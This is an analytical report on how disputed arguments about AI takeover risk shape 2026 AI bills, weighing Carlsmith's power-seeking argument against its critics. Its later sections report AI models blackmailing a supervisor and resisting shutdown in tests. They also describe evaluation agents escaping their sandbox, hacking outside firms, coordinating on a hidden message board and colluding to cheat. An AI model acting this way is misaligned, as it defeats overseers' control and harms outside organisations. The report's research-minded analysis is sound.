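# How contested premises about AI risk enter advocacy and regulation, and how to test what depends on them

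## What a contested premise is and what it means for a demand to depend on one

Since 2023, much of the debate about how governments should regulate AI has concerned harms that have not happened yet. Campaigners, researchers and some company heads argue that AI systems much more capable than today's could escape human control, and they want lawmakers to act before that happens. Other researchers think the reasoning behind this claim is weak. In this report, a demand is a specific thing that advocates ask a government, court or company to do. A legislator, judge or voter usually cannot settle the dispute, but can work out how much of a given demand depends on the disputed claim.

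Two demands from 2026 differ greatly in how much they depend on a contested premise. The milder one would require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they test those models and keep them safe. California already has such a law. It requires companies to publish documentation of their safety practices, including their tests for dangerous capabilities, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with a similar requirement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted another such bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

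The other demand is a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence", proposed in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

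The case for a duty to publish depends on only a few modest premises: some AI systems can cause serious harm, by whatever route; companies know things about them that regulators and researchers don't; and publishing those things does more good than harm. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argued roughly this. They described a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe from future AI, and "ethicists", who worry about present harms such as surveillance and miserable working conditions. Each camp, they argued, has its own reasons to want disclosure, outside audits and a public record of incidents. Representative Sam Liccardo now counts the large developers among the supporters of disclosure and auditing too, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. This broad support is decent evidence that people can want companies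 to publish their plans without believing that AI will escape human control. It doesn't prove the duty wise, since a company can publish a vague plan, follow it exactly and still cause harm.

The case for the ban depends on much more. Superintelligence has to be possible, and near enough to justify legislating now. Building it has to carry a risk of disaster that testing, licensing and supervision could not reduce to a tolerable level. The ban has to work abroad as well as at home, because otherwise the technology goes to whoever ignores the ban. And the harm avoided has to outweigh the cures, discoveries and income forgone.

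Sanders argues mainly that a machine smarter than people might act independently of them. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar on superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which combines two arguments. The argument about the wrong humans would still hold if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. It is less clear whether that argument supports a ban or only strict limits on who may use such a system.

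### The basic terms

An AI system is misaligned if it has goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend and would not want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) compared three published definitions, one about goals, one about behaviour and one that can be read in several ways, and pointed out that they are easy to satisfy. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. So would a real experimental agent that Thorstad mentions, which was rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry and learned to put a bucket over its head. It is therefore easy to show that a system is misaligned, but doing so provides little evidence about whether it is dangerous.

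An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An existential catastrophe could therefore happen without anyone dying, if people could never again change the arrangements they lived under.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Legislators have used different definitions. In early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time they unveiled the bill, the definition quoted by Common Dreams required a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. An AI exactly as good as people at a wide range of office work would meet the earlier definition but not the later one. Neither requires AI to exceed humans by a wide margin,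 and under both, a system can also qualify by being able to disempower humanity. President Trump has meanwhile told his administration to write "super intelligence" wherever government documents would have used "artificial intelligence", which would make the term useless for distinguishing superintelligence from other AI.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Official definitions of this term also differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the two that had gone through the widest consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, is stricter.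 It requires that the system operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition but plainly does not under the Safety Report's.

Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The grading matters because published scenarios often lack detail. In 130 works, Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of those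 12 ended in extinction.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The worry is that each generation might arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to notice a problem and respond. Casar told reporters that the ban bill targets recursive self-improvement. In its report, Common Dreams described this as models building better versions of themselves "without human input", which is a much narrower idea. A laboratory where engineers direct AI systems that write and test the code for the next model has begun the process in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

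### Theory, observation, forecast and value

A premise is a claim that an argument needs in order to reach its conclusion. In the debate about AI risk, a theoretical premise is a claim about what capable agents would tend to do, supported mainly by reasoning about goals and means. The best-known example is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as power, resources and survival. It is usually paired with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

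Real arguments mix theory with forecasts and value judgements. Thorstad sets out a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six premises. The first two are forecasts. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The next three are mostly theory, although they are also about the future: aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power. The sixth premise, that this outcome would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a value judgement. Thorstad cites philosophers whose views would lead one to reject it, for instance because better and more numerous successors might replace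 us.

Observations serve as evidence for the other premises, and people often describe the same observation in quite different terms. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Sanders, lists OpenAI among the companies that have acknowledged their AI "escaping human control" and hacking into other firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident occurred in an internal evaluation "which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Both accounts accept that the break-in happened. One incident won't answer the theoretical question of whether it reveals a tendency that more capable systems would share,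 or an agent that took an instruction to attack further than its makers meant.

A contested premise is one that informed people dispute and that present evidence does not settle. Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A politician's view, whether dismissive or alarmed, does not determine whether a claim is contested or true. Thorstad's criticism does count as informed dispute, because it engages with the arguments in detail. On the other side, prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell take the danger seriously.

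A contested premise may still be true. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which leaves open the possibility that they would. It can also be sensible to act on a premise one doubts, as people do when they insure a house that will probably never burn down. And a premise can stop being contested when events confirm it. There is now a documented case of an AI agent getting from a company's internal test into another company's systems, which was once a prediction.

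Opponents of regulation also rely on contested premises. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure rests on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

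### Three kinds of dependence

A demand depends on a premise when the case for the demand, for its strictness or for its wording would fail if the premise were false. The names below are working labels, not established terms in law or philosophy.

In whole-case dependence, the entire argument for a demand depends on the contested premise. An example is the argument that superintelligence should be banned because nobody could control it. If people could control it, this argument would fail, but there could still be other arguments for the ban. Someone might support it because a superintelligent system would give its owners too much power. Whether or not that is a good argument, it doesn't depend on the premise that nobody could control the system.

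The demand that companies report dangers from models they use only in-house is an example of strictness dependence. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists such a duty in the FRONTIER Act. If criminal customers were the only worry, reporting could start when a model goes on sale. Covering in-house models makes more sense if the model itself might do damage, or if somebody might steal it. Without the premise about the model's own conduct, there would still be a case for a duty to report, but extending it to in-house models would be harder to defend. That extension now rests partly on an observation instead of the premise, because the model in the Hugging Face break-in was one that OpenAI had not released.

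A demand to define "catastrophic risk" to include a model "evading control" of its developer is an example of wording dependence. The phrase comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose definition also covers help with weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If no model ever evades control, that clause never applies, but the others are unaffected. The clause applies to "foreseeable and material" risks, so its drafters had to think such an event possible enough to legislate for, but they did not have to think that capable systems tend towards it.

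Different parts of one bill can show all three kinds of dependence, so it is rarely useful to ask whether the whole bill depends on fears of an AI takeover. It is a mistake to reject a bill because its loudest supporters hold a contested belief, and probably as common a mistake to accept every clause because there is one ordinary reason to support the general idea.

### From open letters to bills, 2023 to 2026

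These demands have a short history. In 2023 leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that Thorstad describes as aimed largely at hypothesised existential risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Hengesbaugh, Cole and colleagues, *California Law Opens American Frontier in AI Model Regulation*). On September 29, 2025, he signed the state's next attempt, SB 53, which relied on disclosure. New York then passed a law too. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third such state on July 6, 2026, and went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The FRONTIER Act reached the House later that month. On September 3 Sanders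 and Casar announced their ban, and on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with it. By late November Trahan had outlined a revised FRONTIER Act but had not released the new text.

### The order of the steps

Judging a demand of this kind starts with establishing exactly what its premises mean, what the objections are and what the evidence shows so far. The next step is to trace how the premises reached the lawmaker, court or campaign in question, since a claim can lose its qualifications on the way. The third is to write out the arguments for and against the demand, premise by premise, and to check the definitions and triggers in the bill or petition for assumptions. The removal test is worth running only after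 these steps. It consists of deleting the contested premise and checking what the remaining ones still support. If they support the whole demand, the dispute about the premise can wait. If they don't, one can estimate how probable the harm would have to be to justify the policy, and look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever side is right. Anthropic's proposals from January to November 2026 are a good test case for the whole procedure because they come from a developer asking for rules that would bind it.

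## The premises about misalignment, the objections to them and the evidence so far

Thorstad points out that most of the theory behind fears of an AI takeover belongs to one of two arguments. In one, capable AI agents seek power and people lose theirs. In the other, AI systems build better successors until they far exceed human ability, perhaps very quickly. The arguments can reinforce each other, but either could be right without the other. Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the power-seeking argument Thorstad criticises, relies less than many writers on recursive self-improvement, so doubting that an "intelligence explosion" will happen isn't enough to reject his argument.

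### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) limits the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gives each step of the argument a rough probability, assuming that the earlier steps hold.

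| Step | Claim about the years to 2070 | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable. | A forecast about technology |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | A forecast about economics and politics |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence |
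| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion between them. | Instrumental convergence |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. | A strong form of instrumental convergence, the systems' abilities, and people's failure to correct the problem |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | A value judgement |

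The alignment step uses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring decent goals. If it did, developers could expect their most capable systems to be the safest. The thesis doesn't imply that bad goals are likely. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the argument also needs the practical claim that developers will struggle to instil the goals they want, or at least to be sure before release that they have succeeded.

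Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a conditional. He says that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of objectives that are partly wrong, we should by default expect it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He gives the example of an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns and, during certain storms, supplies only one of them. This behavior is misaligned and could hurt people, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who tried to disconnect it.

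The main reason to expect this is that power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith doesn't treat the connection as a logical truth, because training might produce systems that plan well but never consider grabbing power. He says this would be great news but doubts it would be easy, because such a system would have enough information to infer that power would help and would have to leave that out of its planning every time.

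People are intelligent planners too, and most of them don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith's answer is that power is usually hard to gain for someone whose abilities roughly match everyone else's and who is constrained by laws, rivals and scruples. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the road to collect a billion-dollar cheque. That seems right, but collecting the cheque harms nobody else. Thorstad's criticism starts from roughly the question of how many people would collect it if doing so ruined their neighbours.

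### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad argues that writers on instrumental convergence conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will in fact pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue enough power to permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeed. Thorstad reads Carlsmith's last two steps as requiring the strongest claim, but thinks the usual arguments mostly support the weakest.

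His own example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer people want permanent control over the human race, and most would find the prospect unappealing. An agent with several goals has to weigh them against each other, so knowing that power is useful for one goal isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. In the standard statement of instrumental convergence, published in 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom moves in a single sentence from saying that something is useful to saying that agents are likely to pursue it.

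The informal argument for the strongest claim has two premises about misalignment. The first is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and the second is that such agents will pursue certain things to the point of disempowering humanity. Mild misalignment, such as overvaluing green tea, isn't enough. The agent must either care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that getting enough of it would outweigh that harm.

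Training can go wrong in two well-documented ways. In reward misspecification, developers reward something close to what they want. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a system that played a boat-racing game for points and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Developers may also fail to notice such faults, because large models are difficult to interpret and a system with bad goals could have reasons to hide them.

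Thorstad replies that these were mostly very simple systems, and that none of the errors was nearly as severe as the argument requires. Language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

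This is weak evidence about how an agent would behave. A model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has tools, a target and many hours to reach it. Thorstad also makes a better, more general point. Anyone who uses the boat and key examples to predict a catastrophe for humanity has to explain why such errors would get worse as systems learn more about the world, when one might expect many of them to become rarer.

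### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a mathematical one. Most of their theorems build on one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which Thorstad examines in detail. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Nobody knows which rewards the agent will care about, so they ask what would be best under most ways of distributing the rewards among the states.

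Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay at spot A or spot B. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent shuts down in those two cases and enters the room in the other four. If the room had nine spots and all ten rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one case in ten.

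Turner and colleagues prove this in a much more general form. They define the power of a state s as follows:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward that the best possible plan would collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which they subtract because power concerns the future. E averages over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first state, which has more options, has at least as much power as the second under most ways of shuffling the rewards. A companion theorem shows that moving towards more options is usually the best choice. Since the model represents shutdown as a single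 state with no way out, avoiding shutdown is usually best too. From this they conjecture that capable agents which value the future highly would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem concerns a different part of the argument. Resistance to shutdown matters a great deal if an agent already intends to disempower humanity, because people then couldn't count on turning it off. But such resistance doesn't show that agents will form that intention. "Power" in the formula means being well placed to get whatever one values, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that too.

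He also points out that, by the same reasoning, the problem would be suspiciously easy to solve. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the room has two, Dreamland contains the highest reward about 98% of the time. Either most agents would choose to go there, and designers have an easy fix, or a sensible agent would realise that a hundred ways of counting sheep are hardly better than being off. The second answer is more plausible, but it implies that the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent will want.

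Thorstad's objection to the shuffling seems the most damaging. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down. That most rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise matters only if training could easily have produced those rearrangements. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Someone who valued those two acts the other way around is possible, but Thorstad didn't have an even chance of becoming that person, and adding blackmail and murder to the options doesn't make it much more likely that he would have preferred a crime. Predicting behavior from the theorem requires an account of how training selects goals, and the model doesn't include training.

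### The shutdown problem

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines attempts to fill that gap. It addresses the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will stop when told to, and won't try to prevent the request, in situations where carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad agrees that self-preservation is useful for many goals, but argues that an existential catastrophe would ruin many goals too, including any that involve people's welfare. So one can't infer that an agent would resist shutdown in those situations without knowing what else it values.

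Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar do include training in their model. They assume that an agent learns some set of rewards that leads to the best behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all such sets are equally likely. Training then doesn't limit how the agent values situations it hasn't met, so the shuffling argument applies to those. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible for current systems, which learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

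Elliott Thornley proved that, under a handful of assumptions about rational preference, an agent that expects to do better running than switched off will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request from a human similarly suggests that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent that cared about the consequences, or about what people want, would take it into account.

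This works only for agents that already care about such things, and someone who believes in the alignment step doubts that AI agents will. Thorstad argues that Thornley's proof can't justify this doubt, because it doesn't address how little an agent would have to care to ignore an emphatic warning. The disagreement therefore depends on how well training instils values, which is more an empirical question than a mathematical one.

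Acting on a wrong diagnosis could also make agents perform worse for no benefit. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference about how long they keep running. In one example that Thorstad discusses, an agent can extend the game and collect two coins instead of one. An agent trained this way chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so on average it collects less than it could. The loss grows with the value of the extra time.

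### How much the argument really needs

Tarsney offers the best reply to Thorstad, partly because he concedes so much. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He assumes its goals are random only in the sense that no outcome is favored in advance and no set of preferences is ruled out except indifference to everything. He then proves, for several definitions of "wider", that agents tend to prefer more power, without relying on the specific reward structure that Turner and colleagues use.

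He then proves that the result has limits. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that wants only to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of disaster. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the boost, because it gives a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two options by "power" could be used to predict both choices. In cases like this, one can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will choose without knowing more about its goals.

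The limits matter much less if an agent has a real chance of near-total power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful whatever one wants, so most agents of the kind Tarsney models would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for total control and trying is dangerous, he expects instrumental convergence to be relatively uninformative. How much one can infer from the premise therefore depends partly on a forecast of how far ahead of everyone else the most capable AI will be.

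Tarsney also observes that precise probabilities are in a sense unnecessary, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would tend towards catastrophe, but someone deciding whether to take precautions needs much less than that.

Carlsmith's own claims are also weaker. His power-seeking step requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his disempowerment step concerns their combined effect. Many agents could each take somewhat too much power without any of them aiming to rule the world. Bales and colleagues mention two ways this might happen. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous, and people might hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones. Thorstad has good grounds for saying that nobody has established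 a general law of catastrophic power-seeking, but a regulator can accept that and still worry about a few bad systems among many thousands.

The weaker premise, however, makes it harder to argue that humans would be permanently disempowered. If only some systems seek power, others might help to stop them, and people would have chances to learn from early failures. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment then has to explain why those defences would fail, which depends on institutions and competition at least as much as on AI. This step isn't needed to argue that AI could cause serious but recoverable damage. Tarsney doesn't defend orthogonality or the difficulty of alignment, and says that future systems may have values that make them uninterested in power.

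Another objection is that AI systems may not pursue goals at all. Carlsmith's reply looks stronger now than it did in 2021. He argued that people want AI to run experiments, sell products and do other tasks that require choosing actions for their results in a complicated world. Training general-purpose planners might also be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and planning might emerge in systems whose designers never asked for it. He was cautious about this, since predictions that AI will need whatever abilities humans use for a task have a poor record. A company could also get its long-term planning from several narrow systems, with one proposing plans, another forecasting earnings and a third predicting whether human judges would approve. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argues that advanced AI without goals is both possible and preferable.

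Companies have since deliberately built agents. Olivia Buzek, an AI engineer quoted in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem*, says that developers often train them to complete a task by any available route. This is close to the selection for goal pursuit that Carlsmith described. It doesn't follow that the agents will pursue power for long or beyond what the task requires, and developers can also train against the power-seeking they can see.

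### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

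Müller and Cannon take the intelligence in the premise about control to be general, like human intelligence but greater. A general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess against a small child, for example, may decide that winning isn't the point. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is only skill at achieving a given goal. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. According to the standard argument, it could work out that being switched off would prevent it from winning, that world domination would help, and perhaps that it should kill everyone, but never that some things matter more than Go. They think this limit is arbitrary, because a system that can reason about enough beyond the game to be dangerous should also be able to question its goal.

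They consider two repairs. The first is relativism about values: if no goal is better than any other, a system that reflects on its goals has nothing to discover. They reply that people who warn of existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is that a system might see what is right but not be motivated to do it. They think this claim would need a substantial defence, and that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

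The second repair is better than Müller and Cannon allow. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can go with which levels of intelligence, but they read it as the much bigger claim that intelligence has no connection to the ability to reflect on goals. A program could think at length about honour and suffering, answer questions about them very well, and still choose its moves by their effect on the game. Something similar happens with people. Bales and colleagues note that many intelligent actors in history threatened large parts of humanity without undergoing the moral transformation that Müller and Cannon expect of a superintelligence.

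The argument can also be made without the word "intelligence". Bales and colleagues say that it depends on whether a system is very good at the tasks that bring power, not on a unified notion of general intelligence. Carlsmith's three properties are already defined this way. Müller and Cannon may well have found a fault in the two-premise argument they reconstructed, but that fault doesn't carry over to Carlsmith's argument. They still give a reason to doubt that arbitrary goals would survive in a system that reflects on them, though nobody has shown how strong that reason is. They also accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

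### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

David Chalmers gave the best-known philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion in 2010. Bales and colleagues set it out in three stages: AI will reach human level, then surpass most humans, then far surpass them. The last stage depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Bostrom's version, the speed of progress depends on how much effort goes into improving AI and how difficult further improvement is. Once AI systems supply most of that effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

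Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether each gain stays proportional to the capability already reached. For example, if each generation of AI is 10% better than the last at designing its successor, the improvement after ten generations is about 2.6-fold and keeps growing. If each gain is instead half the size of the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

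In earlier work that Bales and colleagues discuss, Thorstad argued that Chalmers gives too little reason to expect proportionate returns, and that Bostrom's reasons for thinking that improvement will stay easy are unconvincing. Other sceptics predicted in 2012 that the growth of AI capabilities would soon level off. Agents from OpenAI found previously unknown software flaws in 2026, which counts against that prediction. But progress that took large amounts of human work and investment doesn't prove that returns are proportionate.

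Bales and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, it equals intelligence multiplied by a constant, C(t) = a × I(t). This makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that can be multiplied. If systems can only be ranked by intelligence, "10% more intelligent" has no meaning. The solution is to replace intelligence with something measurable, such as the ability to design and train AI models, and ask whether gains in that ability lead to further gains.

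They also think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than it sounds. It could hold even if progress took years of trial and error, with AI systems suggesting ideas to human engineers, and it only has to hold until AI far exceeds human ability. Chalmers recognised that disasters, shortages or a decision to stop could interrupt the process, but commercial and military competition makes a lasting voluntary stop unlikely. Bales and colleagues conclude, fairly, that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

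Fast self-improvement would make the possibility step in Carlsmith's argument easier to satisfy and would give people less time to correct mistakes before disempowerment. It would also make it more likely that one system got far enough ahead to have a chance at the near-total power that worries Tarsney. Fast self-improvement has no bearing on whether the system would have bad goals.

### Laboratory tests of blackmail and shutdown resistance

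In the experiment that attracted most attention in 2025, researchers gave Claude 4, an Anthropic model, a set of fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad's shutdown paper accepts this as evidence that some leading systems already resist shutdown in some situations. The result supports the claim that agents will sometimes pursue self-preservation by means that most people would call wrong. But the researchers supplied both the threat of shutdown and the material for blackmail, so the result gives little indication of how often such behaviour would arise elsewhere.

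Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

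Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt added that it should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced this to 2%. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace the models.

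Thorstad warns against reading much into these results. The task involved no serious harm, this was one study of one task, and the persistent resistance came largely from one model. He is also right, given the follow-up's findings, that confusion about conflicting instructions explains some of the resistance. A model that has been told to finish a task, but not that stopping takes priority, isn't acting to preserve itself when it continues.

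He goes further and suggests that the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Two of them resisted most of the time until someone told them not to, and the three that resisted most were the most capable. The group is too small to establish a trend, but the pattern is what a believer in instrumental convergence would predict. The experiment supports the claim that agents will pursue a means, in this case continued operation, when it serves their task. It doesn't test orthogonality, or whether a model would resist a clear request while causing a catastrophe.

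### Agents that left their tests in 2026

The laboratory findings came from artificial situations, but in the summer of 2026 agents under test affected real companies. Between July 8 and 13, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. IBM reports that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. The agents had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate, and the host of an IBM podcast says they built another after researchers removed it. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had failed for weeks to notice models colluding to cheat on the tests.

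Similar reports followed. According to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*, Anthropic found three cases in thousands of tests where Claude had obtained internet access. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further incidents on the same day. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that had faked identities to plant malware and another that had broken into a real website. A Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed a company's internal systems. Google also acknowledged an incident.

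One reading is that careless containment caused the incidents. Meta, Anthropic and Google all traced theirs to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. Meta said that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had made the mistake in its case and that the model hadn't escaped from anything. The UK institute acknowledged that its researchers had contributed by providing internet access and turning off some safety filters. Experts at IBM describe agents that aggressively pursued the goals people had given them, in conditions far removed from ordinary use. On this reading, an agent that was told to attack a target and attacked a system outside the test was doing what the company had asked, but in the wrong place.

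OpenAI attributes its own incident to misaligned behaviour. The containment reading is weaker here because a fault in the barrier explains how the agents got out, but hardly explains why they worked together to get past it or why they rebuilt a message board that researchers had taken down. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, including some whose websites the agents had modified, and it is difficult to explain that many notices by a single lapse.

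The two readings are compatible, and in OpenAI's case both are probably right. Better isolation and closer monitoring might have prevented the breach, and the agents still did things their developers didn't want. Calling the behaviour misaligned reveals little about how bad the agents' aims were. As far as the reports show, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. This looks similar to the case of the boat that circled for points, though the agents were far more capable.

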